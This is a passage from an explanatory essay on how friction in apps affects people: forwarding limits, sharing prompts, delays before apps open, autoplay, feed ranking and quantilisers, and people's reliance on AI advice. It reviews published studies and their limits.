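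Slowing a rumour may still help a lot. A team of Brazilian computer scientists, whose work Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues summarise, tracked more than 150,000 images in public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and found that 80% stopped appearing within two days. In the team's model, adapted from the study of epidemics, WhatsApp's limits made content spread about ten times more slowly. If people lose interest in most rumours within two days, delaying a rumour might do nearly as much good as stopping it completely.

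This arithmetic is the same for true and false messages. *The case against efficiency* describes one model, by Jackson and colleagues, in which limits on forwarding do favour the truth. They assume that messages get garbled as people pass them along, so shorter chains leave more of them intact. But shorter chains can't correct a rumour that was false from the start.

### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

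In the first half of 2018, mobs in India killed at least 24 people after rumours about child kidnappers and organ traffickers spread on WhatsApp. The government demanded action and warned the company that it might sue (Fortune, 2018). WhatsApp responded with the first of several limits on forwarding messages.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | Users can forward a message to 20 chats at once, or five in India |
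| January 2019 | The limit of five applies worldwide |
| August 2019 | Messages that have passed through many forwards carry a double arrow and the label "forwarded many times" |
| April 2020 | Users can forward messages with that label to only one chat at a time |
| 2022 | Users can send any message that reached them as a forward to only one group at a time |

WhatsApp can't read users' encrypted messages, so it bases its forwarding limits on how many forwards separate a message from its author rather than on its content. Each message carries a counter, and the app adds one when a recipient forwards it. Someone who receives a message directly from its author can forward it to five chats, all of which may be groups. The next recipients see a single arrow and can also forward it to five chats, but only one can be a group. After five forwards in a row, a double arrow appears and the limit drops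 to one chat.

The counter tracks how many times in a row a message has been forwarded, but not how many people receive it each time. A message forwarded to five large groups gets the same count as one forwarded to a single friend. When Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues ran their tests, a group could hold 1,024 people, so one forward could reach 5,120 people under the first limit, 1,028 under the next and 1,024 under the strictest. The strictest limit therefore makes almost no difference for someone who always picks the largest group. People can also forward the same message again to other chats, so the limits slow them down but don't stop them.

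WhatsApp said that the limit of five had reduced forwarding by 25% (The Jakarta Post, 2020). In April 2020, a few weeks after it introduced the limit of one, it announced a 70% fall in "highly forwarded" messages (The Star, *Spread of viral WhatsApp messages drops by 70% following introduction of forwarding*, 2020). Outsiders can't check either figure. Because of the encryption, nobody can tell how many of the messages that were no longer forwarded were false, and some were presumably jokes, prayers or sound medical advice.

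The 70% drop isn't evidence that people had become more careful, either. If everyone had been forwarding to all five chats allowed, cutting the limit to one would remove 80% of forwards in a single round. We would therefore expect a large drop even if no user stopped to think.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues planned to cite WhatsApp's forwarding limits as a success, but found that almost no one had examined how they worked. They sent messages between test accounts on three devices and confirmed that the app mostly behaved as the company said. They then studied the code of the web version and found that a person with modest technical skill could bypass the forwarding counter and the limits. They also found software by other developers that ignored the limits. They reported their findings to WhatsApp before publishing.

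Forwarding limits can still work if some people evade them. In the example with one person per chat, suppose 5% of forwarders evade the cap of five and still send the rumour to 20 chats. The average rises only to 5.75 chats, R is 0.575, and the rumour still dies out. But if those few people send it to 200 chats each, the average is 14.75 and R is almost 1.5, so the rumour spreads. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues similarly distinguish ordinary users, who are slowed by friction, from "superusers", who spread falsehoods deliberately and will work to get around it.

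When the results were published in 2023, WhatsApp had kept some version of the limits in force for five years, far longer than Twitter kept its best-known experiment.

### Twitter asks for a comment first

On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter began inviting users to add a comment when they pressed the retweet button. Adding one turned the retweet into a "quote tweet", but users could leave the comment box empty and retweet as before. Platformer's *Twitter adds friction* quotes two executives who hoped that people would consider why they were amplifying a tweet and add their own thoughts.

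Twitter (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets rose by 26%, and the two combined fell by 20%. The company said this had slowed misleading information, but only because people were sharing less of everything. Of the additional quote tweets, 45% were a single word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters, so the change produced very little of the commentary Twitter wanted. Twitter restored the old button on 16 December. Engadget's *Retweets are back to normal as Twitter ends its quote tweet experiment* adds that many users hadn't realised they could still retweet in the ordinary way, so some of the fall in sharing may have come from confusion.

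Economists later checked what kind of news had slowed down. Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, examined more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets and found that retweets fell by over 15% on average. Outlets that independent raters had marked as unreliable lost no more than the others, and perhaps less. True news slowed at least as much as false news, as far as one can judge from the outlet. (An unreliable outlet also publishes true stories, so this method would miss users who held back only the false ones.)

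Politics made a larger difference. Retweets of left-leaning outlets fell by about 20%, compared with 5% for right-leaning ones, and visits from Twitter to the outlets' websites followed the same pattern. Ershov and Morales considered several explanations, including bots and the tone of the tweets, and concluded that conservative users were more likely to ignore the box. Sharing of college football teams' tweets also fell less when the college was in a mostly Republican county. The friction changed the political balance of what people saw, even though Twitter applied it equally to everybody.

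Twitter made the change for all its users at once, so there was no control group, and the weeks around an election are unusual. But the results are consistent with each other. People shared less, wrote almost nothing in the box, and didn't become choosier about their sources.

Twitter had also tested the prompt that asked people to open an article before sharing it. This prompt is better targeted, because it appears only when someone is about to share an article they haven't opened. However, *The case against efficiency* notes that little is known about how well such reminders work. If more people opened articles, that would be only weak evidence that they were thinking about what they shared, since a user can open an article and share it without reading past the headline.

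### A second look at an angry reply

Twitter tested another prompt much more rigorously. When software flagged a reply as likely to be offensive, Twitter showed the user her draft and asked whether she wanted to review it. She could edit it, delete it or send it unchanged. When the prompt launched in May 2021, Twitter said that 34% of people in earlier tests had revised their reply or decided not to send it (MPR News, *Want to send a mean tweet?*, 2021).

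*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a six-week randomised trial with 219,052 users. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time. Half of the users saw the prompt whenever they wrote a qualifying reply in English, up to twice a day, and the other half never saw it. The software was fairly accurate. Five people rated each reply in a sample of the qualifying ones, and most of the five called the reply toxic in 95% of cases.

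After seeing the prompt, users sent 69% of their replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Katsaros and colleagues compared 100 revised replies with the originals and judged 37 to be less offensive and three more offensive. The other 60 were about as offensive as before, often because the user had made only trivial changes or put asterisks in a swear word. Overall, the prompt led users to cancel or tone down about 17% of the replies that triggered it.

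Overall, people in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group (5.8 each, compared with 6.2). The effect is much smaller than 17% partly because most of the offensive replies didn't trigger a prompt. Users in the control group wrote only about two replies each that met all the conditions for a prompt, including the daily limit.

The most important difference from the quote tweet experiment is that this prompt reduced offensive replies without reducing the total number of replies. The effect also lasted beyond the prompt itself. Both groups were equally likely to write a first offensive reply, but 12.9% fewer people in the prompted group wrote a fifth, even though users became less willing to change their drafts as they saw more prompts.

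It is harder to say what those people had learned. The software that triggered the prompt also measured the results, so it might have recorded a user who learned to disguise her insults as less offensive. One finding does suggest a real change. Strangers who replied to the tweets, and who never saw a prompt themselves, sent offensive replies 2.9% of the time when the tweet's author was in the prompted group and 3.1% when the author was in the control group. The gap is small, but disguised insults alone wouldn't easily explain it.

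Katsaros and colleagues also expected the prompt to save people from posts they would regret, which should have led to fewer deleted tweets. The number of deletions didn't change, but users deleted about 18 tweets each during the trial, for all sorts of reasons, so a small drop in regretted insults would be hard to detect.

All this evidence is about how Twitter's users responded before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, so it is a poor guide to what X shows its users now. Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and others introduced similar prompts, but Katsaros and colleagues found that none had published detailed results.

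In 2016 Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, replaced the blank box for reporting a "suspicious person" with a series of questions. Users who mentioned the person's race also had to describe details such as hair, clothing and shoes before continuing. According to *The case against efficiency*, Nextdoor found that racial profiling fell by 75%, while the number of abandoned reports rose by 50%. The questions evidently made some users think harder about what they had seen. Nextdoor never published the study, and nobody outside the company knows how many of the abandoned reports would have been useful warnings.

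### Asking whether a headline is true

Psychologists have tried using the pause to make people think about accuracy. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023) summarises two lines of experiments. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked people to rate the accuracy of one headline before scrolling through an imitation news feed, and these people shared better material than a control group. Lisa Fazio asked people to explain why a headline was true or false, and they became less likely to share false ones.

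Rating a single headline reminds people to consider accuracy, on the theory that most care about it but get distracted. Giving an explanation requires people to produce a reason, which is about as close to deliberation as a prompt can get, but it takes longer and would be hard to demand for every post. With either task, volunteers who have just answered questions about accuracy may guess what the researchers hope to see.

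Later work supports the reminder but suggests its effect is modest. In *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, Calianos, Seo and colleagues (2024) measured "discernment", the gap between people's willingness to share true news and false news. A reminder about accuracy improved discernment a little, while making people feel warmer towards the opposing party had no measurable effect on it.

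In *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) compared several kinds of friction. During the 2022 US midterm campaign, they showed 3,501 American Twitter users four political tweets, two true and two false, and asked whether they would like to retweet one from their own accounts. Without any intervention, 28% shared a false tweet and 30% shared a true one. The other groups differed from that baseline as follows, in percentage points:

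| What people met before sharing | False tweets | True tweets |
|---|---|---|
| An extra confirmation click | −3.6 | No effect |
| A warning to think carefully because false news is common | −11.5 | +8.1 |
| A notice that fact-checkers had examined the two false tweets | −13.6 | −7.8 |
| A request to rate all four tweets for accuracy and political slant | −14.1 | No effect |

The extra click had the smallest effect of the four, though it is the purest form of friction because it adds effort without giving a reason. The fact-check notice concerned only the false tweets, yet it also reduced sharing of the true ones. The warning reduced total sharing by only about three points and shifted much of the rest from false tweets to true ones, as one would expect if people were choosing more carefully.

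However, participants could share only one of the four tweets, so anyone who rejected a false one could easily share a true one instead. On a real feed, a person who decides against sharing a false story may just scroll on. The 8.1-point rise in true sharing is therefore probably larger than it would be there, though the fall in false sharing doesn't have the same problem.

Guriev and colleagues also asked participants how accurate they thought each tweet was, and used the answers to estimate why each measure worked. Changes in these beliefs explained almost none of the effect, even for the fact-checks. According to their model, the measures worked by making sharing more of a nuisance and by reminding people that their reputation was at stake, and the warning gave the strongest reminder for the least nuisance. If that is right, people already had a fair idea of which tweets were doubtful,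 and the warning made them act on it. This achieves less than teaching people to judge the news, but it still counts as reconsidering, and it fits the definition of autonomy reasonably well because most people would endorse a wish not to spread falsehoods.

### From one person's pause to a whole network

A small change in each person's behaviour can have a large effect on a chain of messages. In the first rumour, with one person per chat and a cap of 20, R is 2. If a prompt made everyone 15% less likely to forward it, R would fall to 1.7, and the tenth round would bring in about 20,000 new readers instead of 102,400. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, a 2022 modelling paper, reports that accuracy prompts improve people's discernment by 10 to 20%, and that earlier simulations had found similar amplification in several kinds of network.

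Jahn and colleagues find a less encouraging result for friction alone. In their simulation, software "agents" follow one another and either write new posts or share posts from their feeds. They normally favour the most engaging posts, and engagement is unrelated to quality. Friction stops some agents from sharing, and an agent that encounters it may "learn" to choose posts by quality instead.

Friction without learning reduced the number of posts but did not change their average quality. When friction blocked one in ten attempts to share and every agent that encountered it learned, average quality rose by more than a third. More friction did not raise quality further, because it also blocked good posts from agents that had already learned.

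Both results follow fairly directly from the assumptions. Friction in the model applies equally to good and bad posts, so friction alone can't improve the mix, and the researchers decide in advance how often a prompt teaches people to recognise quality. The simulation is still useful for showing how little friction would be needed if prompts did teach this. Jahn and colleagues suggest a short quiz on the platform's own rules before a user can share or like a post. It would take an experiment to find out whether such a quiz would teach people anything.

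The final version appeared in the journal npj Complexity in 2025. *The case against efficiency*, which the same journal published in January 2026, concludes that prompts aimed at individuals are less reliable at scale than changes to the network itself, such as forwarding limits. It gives the example of Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X. The notes made individuals much less likely to share a post, but they came too late to change how far it spread. This is a good reason to doubt that survey results will carry over to a platform. But the paper's main evidence for forwarding limits comes from simulations, so the comparison is a little unfair to prompts that have been tested on real users.

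In November 2025, the University of Copenhagen (2025) said that Jahn and her colleagues wanted to test their quiz in a real setting next. They hope a large platform will help. If none does, they plan to use a simulated one.

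## Can a feed be made less compelling and still serve its users?

A pause before sharing changes what users share but doesn't limit how long they can scroll. To change how long users stay and what they see, designers have to alter the feed itself or how users enter it.

Attempts to make feeds less compelling take two forms. The first is friction in the strict sense, which slows the user with a delay before an app opens, a stopping point in an endless page, or a reminder after an hour. The second changes the software so that it steers the user less, or towards a better target, without slowing her down.

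Shorter sessions don't always mean that a feed is serving its users better. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, breaks help people when content is very moreish (it leaves them wanting more) but otherwise waste their time. A good test would therefore measure both how long people stay and whether they are glad of the change. Few studies have measured both.

### Six seconds before the app opens

"one sec" is a phone app that people install to curb their use of other apps. Users list the apps they open too often, most commonly Instagram. When they tap one of these apps, one sec first shows a short animation, by default a six-second breathing exercise, and then offers two buttons, one to continue to the app and one to turn back.

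David Grüning and colleagues (2023) followed 280 new users of the app one sec for six weeks. *Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app*, a summary of Grüning's dissertation, describes the research as a collaboration with a commercial partner. On average, people turned back 36% of the times that one sec interrupted their attempt to open an app. By the sixth week, attempts had also fallen by 37%. For every 100 attempts in the first week, there were 63 in the sixth, and people went through with about 43 of them, so actual openings were down by 57%. Participants also said they spent less time on the apps and were more satisfied with how they used them.

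These figures compare people with their own first week, not with similar people who had no such app. People probably install one sec when their phone habits are bothering them most, and some of them would have cut down anyway.

A separate online experiment offered 500 people short social media videos and tested each of the three features of one sec: the delay, the option to turn back, and a message inviting them to think about what they were doing. The option to turn back reduced viewing the most. The delay also reduced viewing, but the message had no effect.

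This is some evidence against the idea that friction works by making people deliberate, since the feature that asked them to deliberate was the one that failed. But a person may not need to be told to think. If she already half wishes she weren't opening Instagram, a button saying she doesn't want to open it lets her act on that wish. Guriev and colleagues' results on false news were similar, because people seemed to know which tweets were doubtful before anything prompted them.

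*A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) covered a longer period. It analysed 1.3 million interruptions from 1,039 people who had used one sec for an average of 13 weeks. Attempts to open the chosen apps fell steeply at first and then levelled off. Overall, people chose not to continue to the app a third of the time, but that share also declined.

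The decline has two possible explanations. One participant reported tapping on apps mindlessly in the past but now mostly opening them for a reason, which would leave fewer mindless attempts to turn back from. Another said that the wait had become "just something that I have to do to get into Instagram". Both kinds of user would look the same in the log. More than a quarter of users also had at least one gap of two days or more in their records, which the researchers count as a break from one sec, and attempts tended to rise just before a break.

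The sample is somewhat biased in the app's favor, because the researchers recruited people through a banner inside one sec and anyone who had already deleted it could not take part. One of the researchers also makes the app. Both studies measured how often people opened apps, not how long they spent in them. Someone who opens Instagram half as often but stays twice as long each time has saved no time, although the participants' own reports suggest that this wasn't typical.

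### Autoplay and the endless page

Netflix starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer does something. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) describes a randomised experiment with 76 regular viewers in the United States. Half turned autoplay off and the rest kept it on. After 10 to 17 days, they all requested their personal data from Netflix, as privacy law entitles them to, and gave the researchers their viewing histories.

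Before the experiment, participants watched about 50 minutes a day, in sessions of about 56 minutes. Turning autoplay off had these effects, relative to the group that kept it:

| Measure | Effect of turning autoplay off |
|---|---|
| Watching per day | 21 minutes less |
| Length of a session | 17.6 minutes shorter |
| Gap between programmes in a session | 24 seconds longer |
| Time between sessions | No clear change |

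The extra 24 seconds can't account for the lost 21 minutes, since a few longer gaps in an evening add up to only a minute or two. Most of the difference must come from people who reached the end of an episode and stopped. One participant, who now had to pick up the remote after each episode, noticed for the first time how many had gone by.

However, both groups watched more than they had in the previous six months, perhaps because the study made them think about Netflix, and the group without autoplay increased its viewing by less. With 38 people in each group, the true effect could be much smaller or larger than 21 minutes. The records also show what Netflix played, not what people watched. Several participants used Netflix to fall asleep, and autoplay may have kept episodes running after they did. Some of the reduction was probably in this kind of playback, which users would not miss.

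Before the study, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, but 62% didn't like the idea of programmes playing automatically. Afterwards, about half of those who had gone without autoplay planned to turn it back on, mostly because it was convenient, and about a third planned to leave it off. They answered without knowing how much less their group had watched. The experiment is decent evidence for leaving autoplay off by default, but not for removing it.

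An endless feed has no natural stopping point, so the designer has to add one. Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024), in *Design Frictions on Social Media*, tried one after every post. They built an imitation social media app with 30 posts and gave it to 30 students. Half the students could scroll freely. The others had to choose a reaction, such as "Inspiring!", or press "not interested" before they could see the next post.

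The students who had to react were much better at recognising the posts later. But they also took 8.67 minutes to get through them, compared with 3.33 minutes for the free scrollers, and the extra time alone would have helped them remember more. About half (53%) found the reactions frustrating, and only three of the 15 wanted more apps to work this way. On a real platform, unlike in this 30-post imitation, each forced reaction would also give the recommender a little more information about the user, so friction meant to make the feed less compelling might help it target the user better.

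A gentler version seems to annoy people less. Ruiz and colleagues cite an experiment in which Twitter users sorted accounts into lists and received a notice when they had seen everything new. They felt more in control of their scrolling than with the endless feed.

Designers must also decide how forceful an interruption should be. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) tested an app on the phones of 104 people for a week. After someone had scrolled through short videos on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook or YouTube for 15 minutes, the app did one of three things at random: it showed a pop-up suggesting a break, made the picture steadily harder to see, or made the phone vibrate more and more. The two gradual versions built up over about three and a half minutes.

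The pop-up got people to stop scrolling soonest, but those who ignored it soon rated it poorly. Ratings of the fading picture held steady. The type of interruption mattered a lot for impulsive people, while people who scored low on impulsivity responded in much the same way to all three. The plain pop-up worked best for impulsive people, which is a little surprising because one might expect them to dismiss it. The study compared the interruptions only with each other, so it doesn't show how much scrolling any of them prevented.

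An earlier study by the same group suggested that the setting matters too. *Scrolling in the Deep* (Meinhardt, Rietzler and Elhaidary, 2025) followed 72 people and found that those who were at home and in low spirits responded more slowly to an interruption. The larger study found little such effect.

### TikTok's one-hour prompt

TikTok shows teenagers a prompt by default after 60 minutes of use in a day. More than a dozen American states sued the company in October 2024, alleging that it had designed its app to addict children. Allyn (2024) reported for NPR that internal documents quoted in Kentucky's complaint were made public by mistake.

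According to the complaint, TikTok tested the prompt and found that teenagers' average use fell by 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) adds that TikTok judged the tool by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", rather than by how much time teenagers spent. Louisville Public Media (2024) reported that another document called the tool useful as a talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

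The complaint also says that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt cut use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day (ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*). If that is right, the company had decided in advance how much the prompt would be allowed to reduce use. When the effect was far smaller than expected, TikTok left the tool as it was. These are allegations by Kentucky, which chose passages that helped its lawsuit, but the test result is a number that doesn't depend on the state's interpretation.

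Unlike one sec, the prompt arrives after an hour, when the user is already absorbed. It also came to teenagers by default, whereas users of one sec went looking for help. The Nebraska Attorney General quotes an admission in another TikTok document that young users "have minimal ability to self-regulate effectively". If the company believed that, it had little reason to expect much from a reminder that leaves the decision to those users.

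Limits that people set for themselves do somewhat better. In a three-week randomised trial of an app called Wellspent, 35 iPhone users chose a time limit for the apps that troubled them and saw a full-screen reminder whenever a session exceeded it. Another 35 went without the app. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* reports that a third of the reminders led people to stop within a minute, and that this share was unchanged a week later. Time on their most troublesome apps fell significantly, according to *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*. But the effect on the trial's main measure, a questionnaire about problematic use, narrowly missed statistical significance.

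Some of the evidence on limits is too weak to use. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* tested the iPhone's built-in limits for a week and found no significant fall in screen time, but only 12 people set limits and 10 served as the comparison, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

### Newest posts first

None of these measures changes how the feed is ranked. A user who decides against opening Instagram half the time still sees, on her other visits, whatever the software predicts will hold her attention.

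The simplest way to reduce that steering is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts she follows, newest first. The order doesn't depend on any prediction about her, although it favours accounts that post often. A non-profiled feed ranks posts without using data about the viewer, and EU law requires the largest platforms to offer one. It might show everyone in a city the same popular posts. Popularity is also a form of engagement, so the feed would still be optimising for the same proxy, using everybody's clicks instead of hers.

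A third possibility is user controls, such as a list of muted words or a "not interested" button, which let users correct the ranking themselves. But people seldom use such buttons, so the software learns far more from what they click.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested chronological feeds by moving a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the normal ranking to newest-first order during the 2020 American election. They worked with Meta, which owns both platforms.

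These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there. Guess and colleagues report that political content and content from untrustworthy sources increased on both platforms, while uncivil content and slurs decreased on Facebook. The normal ranking had evidently been limiting some unreliable material, perhaps because Meta had designed it to, so removing it made the feed less compelling but also removed that filter.

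According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, which introduces an interview with Guess, neither chronological feeds nor the removal of reshared posts changed users' political attitudes. However, the experiment altered the feeds of only a sample of users, so politicians and publishers were still writing for the ranked feed. They might write differently if a whole platform switched, and a trial of this kind can't detect that.

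The fall in time spent is ambiguous, as session length was in the potato chip model. The normal ranking may have been keeping people longer than they wanted, or the chronological feed may have been duller. Finding out which requires asking users what they think of the posts.

### Ranking by what people say they want

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and had them install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers separately collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that the user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. For each tweet, they reported what emotions its author expressed,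 how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The results are in standard deviations, which measure how much tweets normally differ from each other. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Tweets picked by Twitter's ranking, compared with the newest | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
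| Hostility towards a political opponent | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most here. Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly better than the newest ones, so engagement wasn't a terrible proxy, though the gain was small for the effort that goes into such systems. With political tweets, ranking did worse than showing the newest ones, and it picked angrier tweets that people were less keen to see. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Kleinberg and colleagues' model allows for this combination, in which people stay longer with content they value less.

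Milli and colleagues then constructed a hypothetical third feed. They scored the 20 or so tweets that each person had rated, giving 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the most points. This stated-preference feed was less partisan than Twitter's ranking and contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness.

The feed was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much as before towards her opponents. When asked what they want, people apparently choose to see fewer insults aimed at their own side. This challenges the view that reflection reliably leads to more generous choices, because people seem to favour their own side on reflection as well as on impulse.

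This may be fixable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and readers saw no more from their own side than in the other feeds. But breaking ties this way adds the researchers' judgement to the user's, and someone has to decide which judgements to add.

The stated-preference feed was bound to score well on stated preference, since the researchers built it from those answers. Nobody used it, so its effect on time spent is unknown. It also chose from only 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. With thousands to choose from, it might have found civil tweets from the other side that people would have welcomed. X has since replaced the ranking that the researchers audited.

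The audit and the Facebook experiment disagree less than they seem to. Milli and colleagues measured how readers felt about the other political side just after reading a tweet, while Guess and colleagues measured attitudes weeks or months later. A feed could easily irritate people every evening without changing their political attitudes.

### How much does the quality of the ranking matter?

If a finely tuned feed keeps people watching, a slightly worse one should make it easier to stop. Netflix has tested something close to the reverse. In a field experiment reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a better recommender raised viewing hours by 0.37%, the number of days on which people watched anything by 0.21%, and the number of distinct titles they watched by 1.2%. The paper also cites an estimate by Zielnicki and colleagues that returning to the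 main recommendation method of ten years ago would cut the number of days on which people watch anything by 4%.

These effects are small compared with the 21 minutes a day from switching off autoplay. The comparison is rough because the 21 minutes comes from a study of 76 volunteers and the 4% from a statistical model. Still, it suggests that on a service like Netflix, a small change to the interface may affect viewing more than a decade of better predictions does. This might not hold for TikTok, where a viewer judges a new video every few seconds and better predictions could improve hundreds of selections in an evening.

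*WatchLens* (2026) tested more varied video suggestions. Thirty students used an experimental video site for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. For two days the site suggested similar videos beside the one playing, and for the other two it suggested a more varied set. With varied suggestions, students more often broke off a chain of videos and went back to the main feed, but they then started another chain, and they left the site about as often with either set. Because they had agreed to stay for 20 minutes, they weren't really free to leave early, so the study provides little evidence about whether variety helps people stop.

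### Picking at random from the best

A chronological feed optimises less hard by abandoning prediction, which is a crude method. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, proposed a more precise one for AI systems in general. In the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), she imagines a machine that is told to win money on the stock market and does not account for whether it causes a crash. The danger comes from maximising a proxy that leaves out something that matters.

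Taylor's alternative is the "quantiliser". It needs a set of ordinary options, meaning some unremarkable way of choosing that people already consider safe enough, and a number q between 0 and 1. It works in three steps:

1. Rank the ordinary options by their score on the proxy.
2. Keep the top share q, such as the top tenth.
3. Pick one of those at random, with the same relative odds as in ordinary choice.

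Section 1's invented feed, which picked at random among all posts that scored above 0.25, was a crude relative of this.

The attraction is a guarantee about harms that nobody has thought of. When q is 0.1, the quantiliser never picks anything from the bottom nine-tenths. Each option in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as it was, because the odds have to add up to 1 again. So no option ever becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under ordinary choice:

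chance of picking an option ≤ (1/q) × its ordinary chance

Multiply both sides by the harm that the option does, add up over all the options, and the result is:

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × ordinary expected harm

The argument requires only that harm is never negative, so no one has to know what the harm is or which options cause it.

Suppose a feed has 1,000 candidate posts, with predicted engagement spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that picking one at random counts as ordinary choice. One post is a fake charity appeal that costs the average reader who sees it $100, and its makers have tuned it so well that it has the highest predicted engagement.

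| Rule for filling the top slot | Posts in the draw | Average score | Expected loss to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest score | 1 | 1.00 | $100 |
| q = 0.01 | 10 | 0.996 | $10 |
| q = 0.1 | 100 | 0.95 | $1 |
| q = 0.5 | 500 | 0.75 | $0.20 |
| Ordinary choice (q = 1) | 1,000 | 0.50 | $0.10 |

With q at 0.1, the feed gives up 5% of its score and cuts the expected loss from $100 to $1. That is ten times the ordinary loss of 10 cents, the most the guarantee allows, because the harmful post has the top score. If harmful posts scored no better than others, the loss would stay at 10 cents. Real feeds may give up more than 5%, because random picking serves users less well when a few posts are far better than the rest.

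The guarantee protects well against harms that are rare in ordinary choice but poorly against common ones. If a fifth of ordinary posts are needlessly angry, then at q = 0.1 the formula allows up to ten times that share, or 200%, and so rules out nothing. The anger that Milli and colleagues found in political tweets is a common harm, and content that leaves people wanting more probably is too.

The guarantee also covers only one pick at a time. Some harms come from a combination, such as ten posts about dieting in a row, none of which would matter alone. Over ten picks, the factor of 1/q compounds to (1/q)^10, which is ten billion at q = 0.1. The guarantee depends, too, on the candidates being ordinary posts. If a platform drew its 1,000 candidates from posts already chosen for engagement, the guarantee would be relative to that pool, however bad it was.

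For most AI systems, a quantiliser is hard to build because nobody can list and score every possible action. A feed is an unusually easy case because its software already scores every candidate and would need only one more step to pick at random. Yet no deployed feed is known to use a quantiliser, and *Explained simply quantilizers* calls the idea "just theoretical right now". Many recommenders add a little randomness, but usually to learn how people react to new posts, which makes later optimisation more precise.

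### Which changes made a difference

| Change | Time or use | Users' opinion | What users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay with an exit (one sec) | Far fewer openings | More satisfied, by their own account | Not studied |
| Autoplay off | Less viewing, shorter sessions | About half wanted it back | Not studied |
| A reaction required for every post | Longer on the same posts | About half frustrated | No change |
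| TikTok's one-hour prompt | Almost no effect | Not disclosed | Not studied |
| Chronological feed | Substantially less time | Barely better or worse on Twitter; better for political tweets | More political and untrustworthy content; less incivility on Facebook |
| Ranking by stated preference | Untested | Higher by design | Less anger, fewer political opponents |
| Quantiliser | Untested | Untested | Untested |

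This evidence suggests that making a feed less compelling is fairly easy. Use fell more when people had to take a small action to continue, or when leaving became as easy as staying. A late reminder from a company with little interest in making it work barely reduced use.

It is much less certain that a less compelling feed serves its users better. The happiest users in the table are those of one sec, who chose their own friction, picked the apps it applied to and could remove it at any time. The Netflix viewers accepted a change because a study required it, and more of them wanted to undo it than to keep it. Changes to the ranking are more likely to improve what people see, but the most promising one exists only as a re-sorted list of 20 tweets. To find out whether users are better served, a platform would have to rank by stated preference for several months, let its users leave when they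 liked, and ask them at the end which feed they wanted to keep.

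## Does friction stop people from accepting AI advice too easily?

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Researchers can count how often people do this when the decision has a right answer. Many decisions do, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture or whether a forecast will come true. It is hard to say whether a feed serves its users, because there is no right answer to check an evening's scrolling against.

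The friction researchers have studied most is the cognitive forcing function, a step that makes a person think before seeing or accepting a machine's recommendation. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor might work through a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" or have to rule out one alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

### Good and bad acceptances

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing one from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites what it finds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

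CORA's advice could help or harm only when the doctor and CORA disagreed and one of them was right. This happened 219 times:

| | Doctor accepted the advice | Doctor rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first | 110 (error corrected) | 61 (good advice wasted) |
| CORA wrong, doctor right at first | 17 (overreliance) | 31 (error avoided) |

The doctors accepted 64% of the right advice and 35% of the wrong advice. Suppose friction made them a fifth less likely to accept any advice, right or wrong. Overreliance would fall from 17 cases to about 14, but corrected errors would also fall, from 110 to 88. A researcher who measured only overreliance would see the three avoided mistakes and miss the 22 errors left uncorrected.

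Friction therefore has to make people more selective as well as more reluctant. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measure this with a ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of right advice accepted ÷ share of wrong advice accepted

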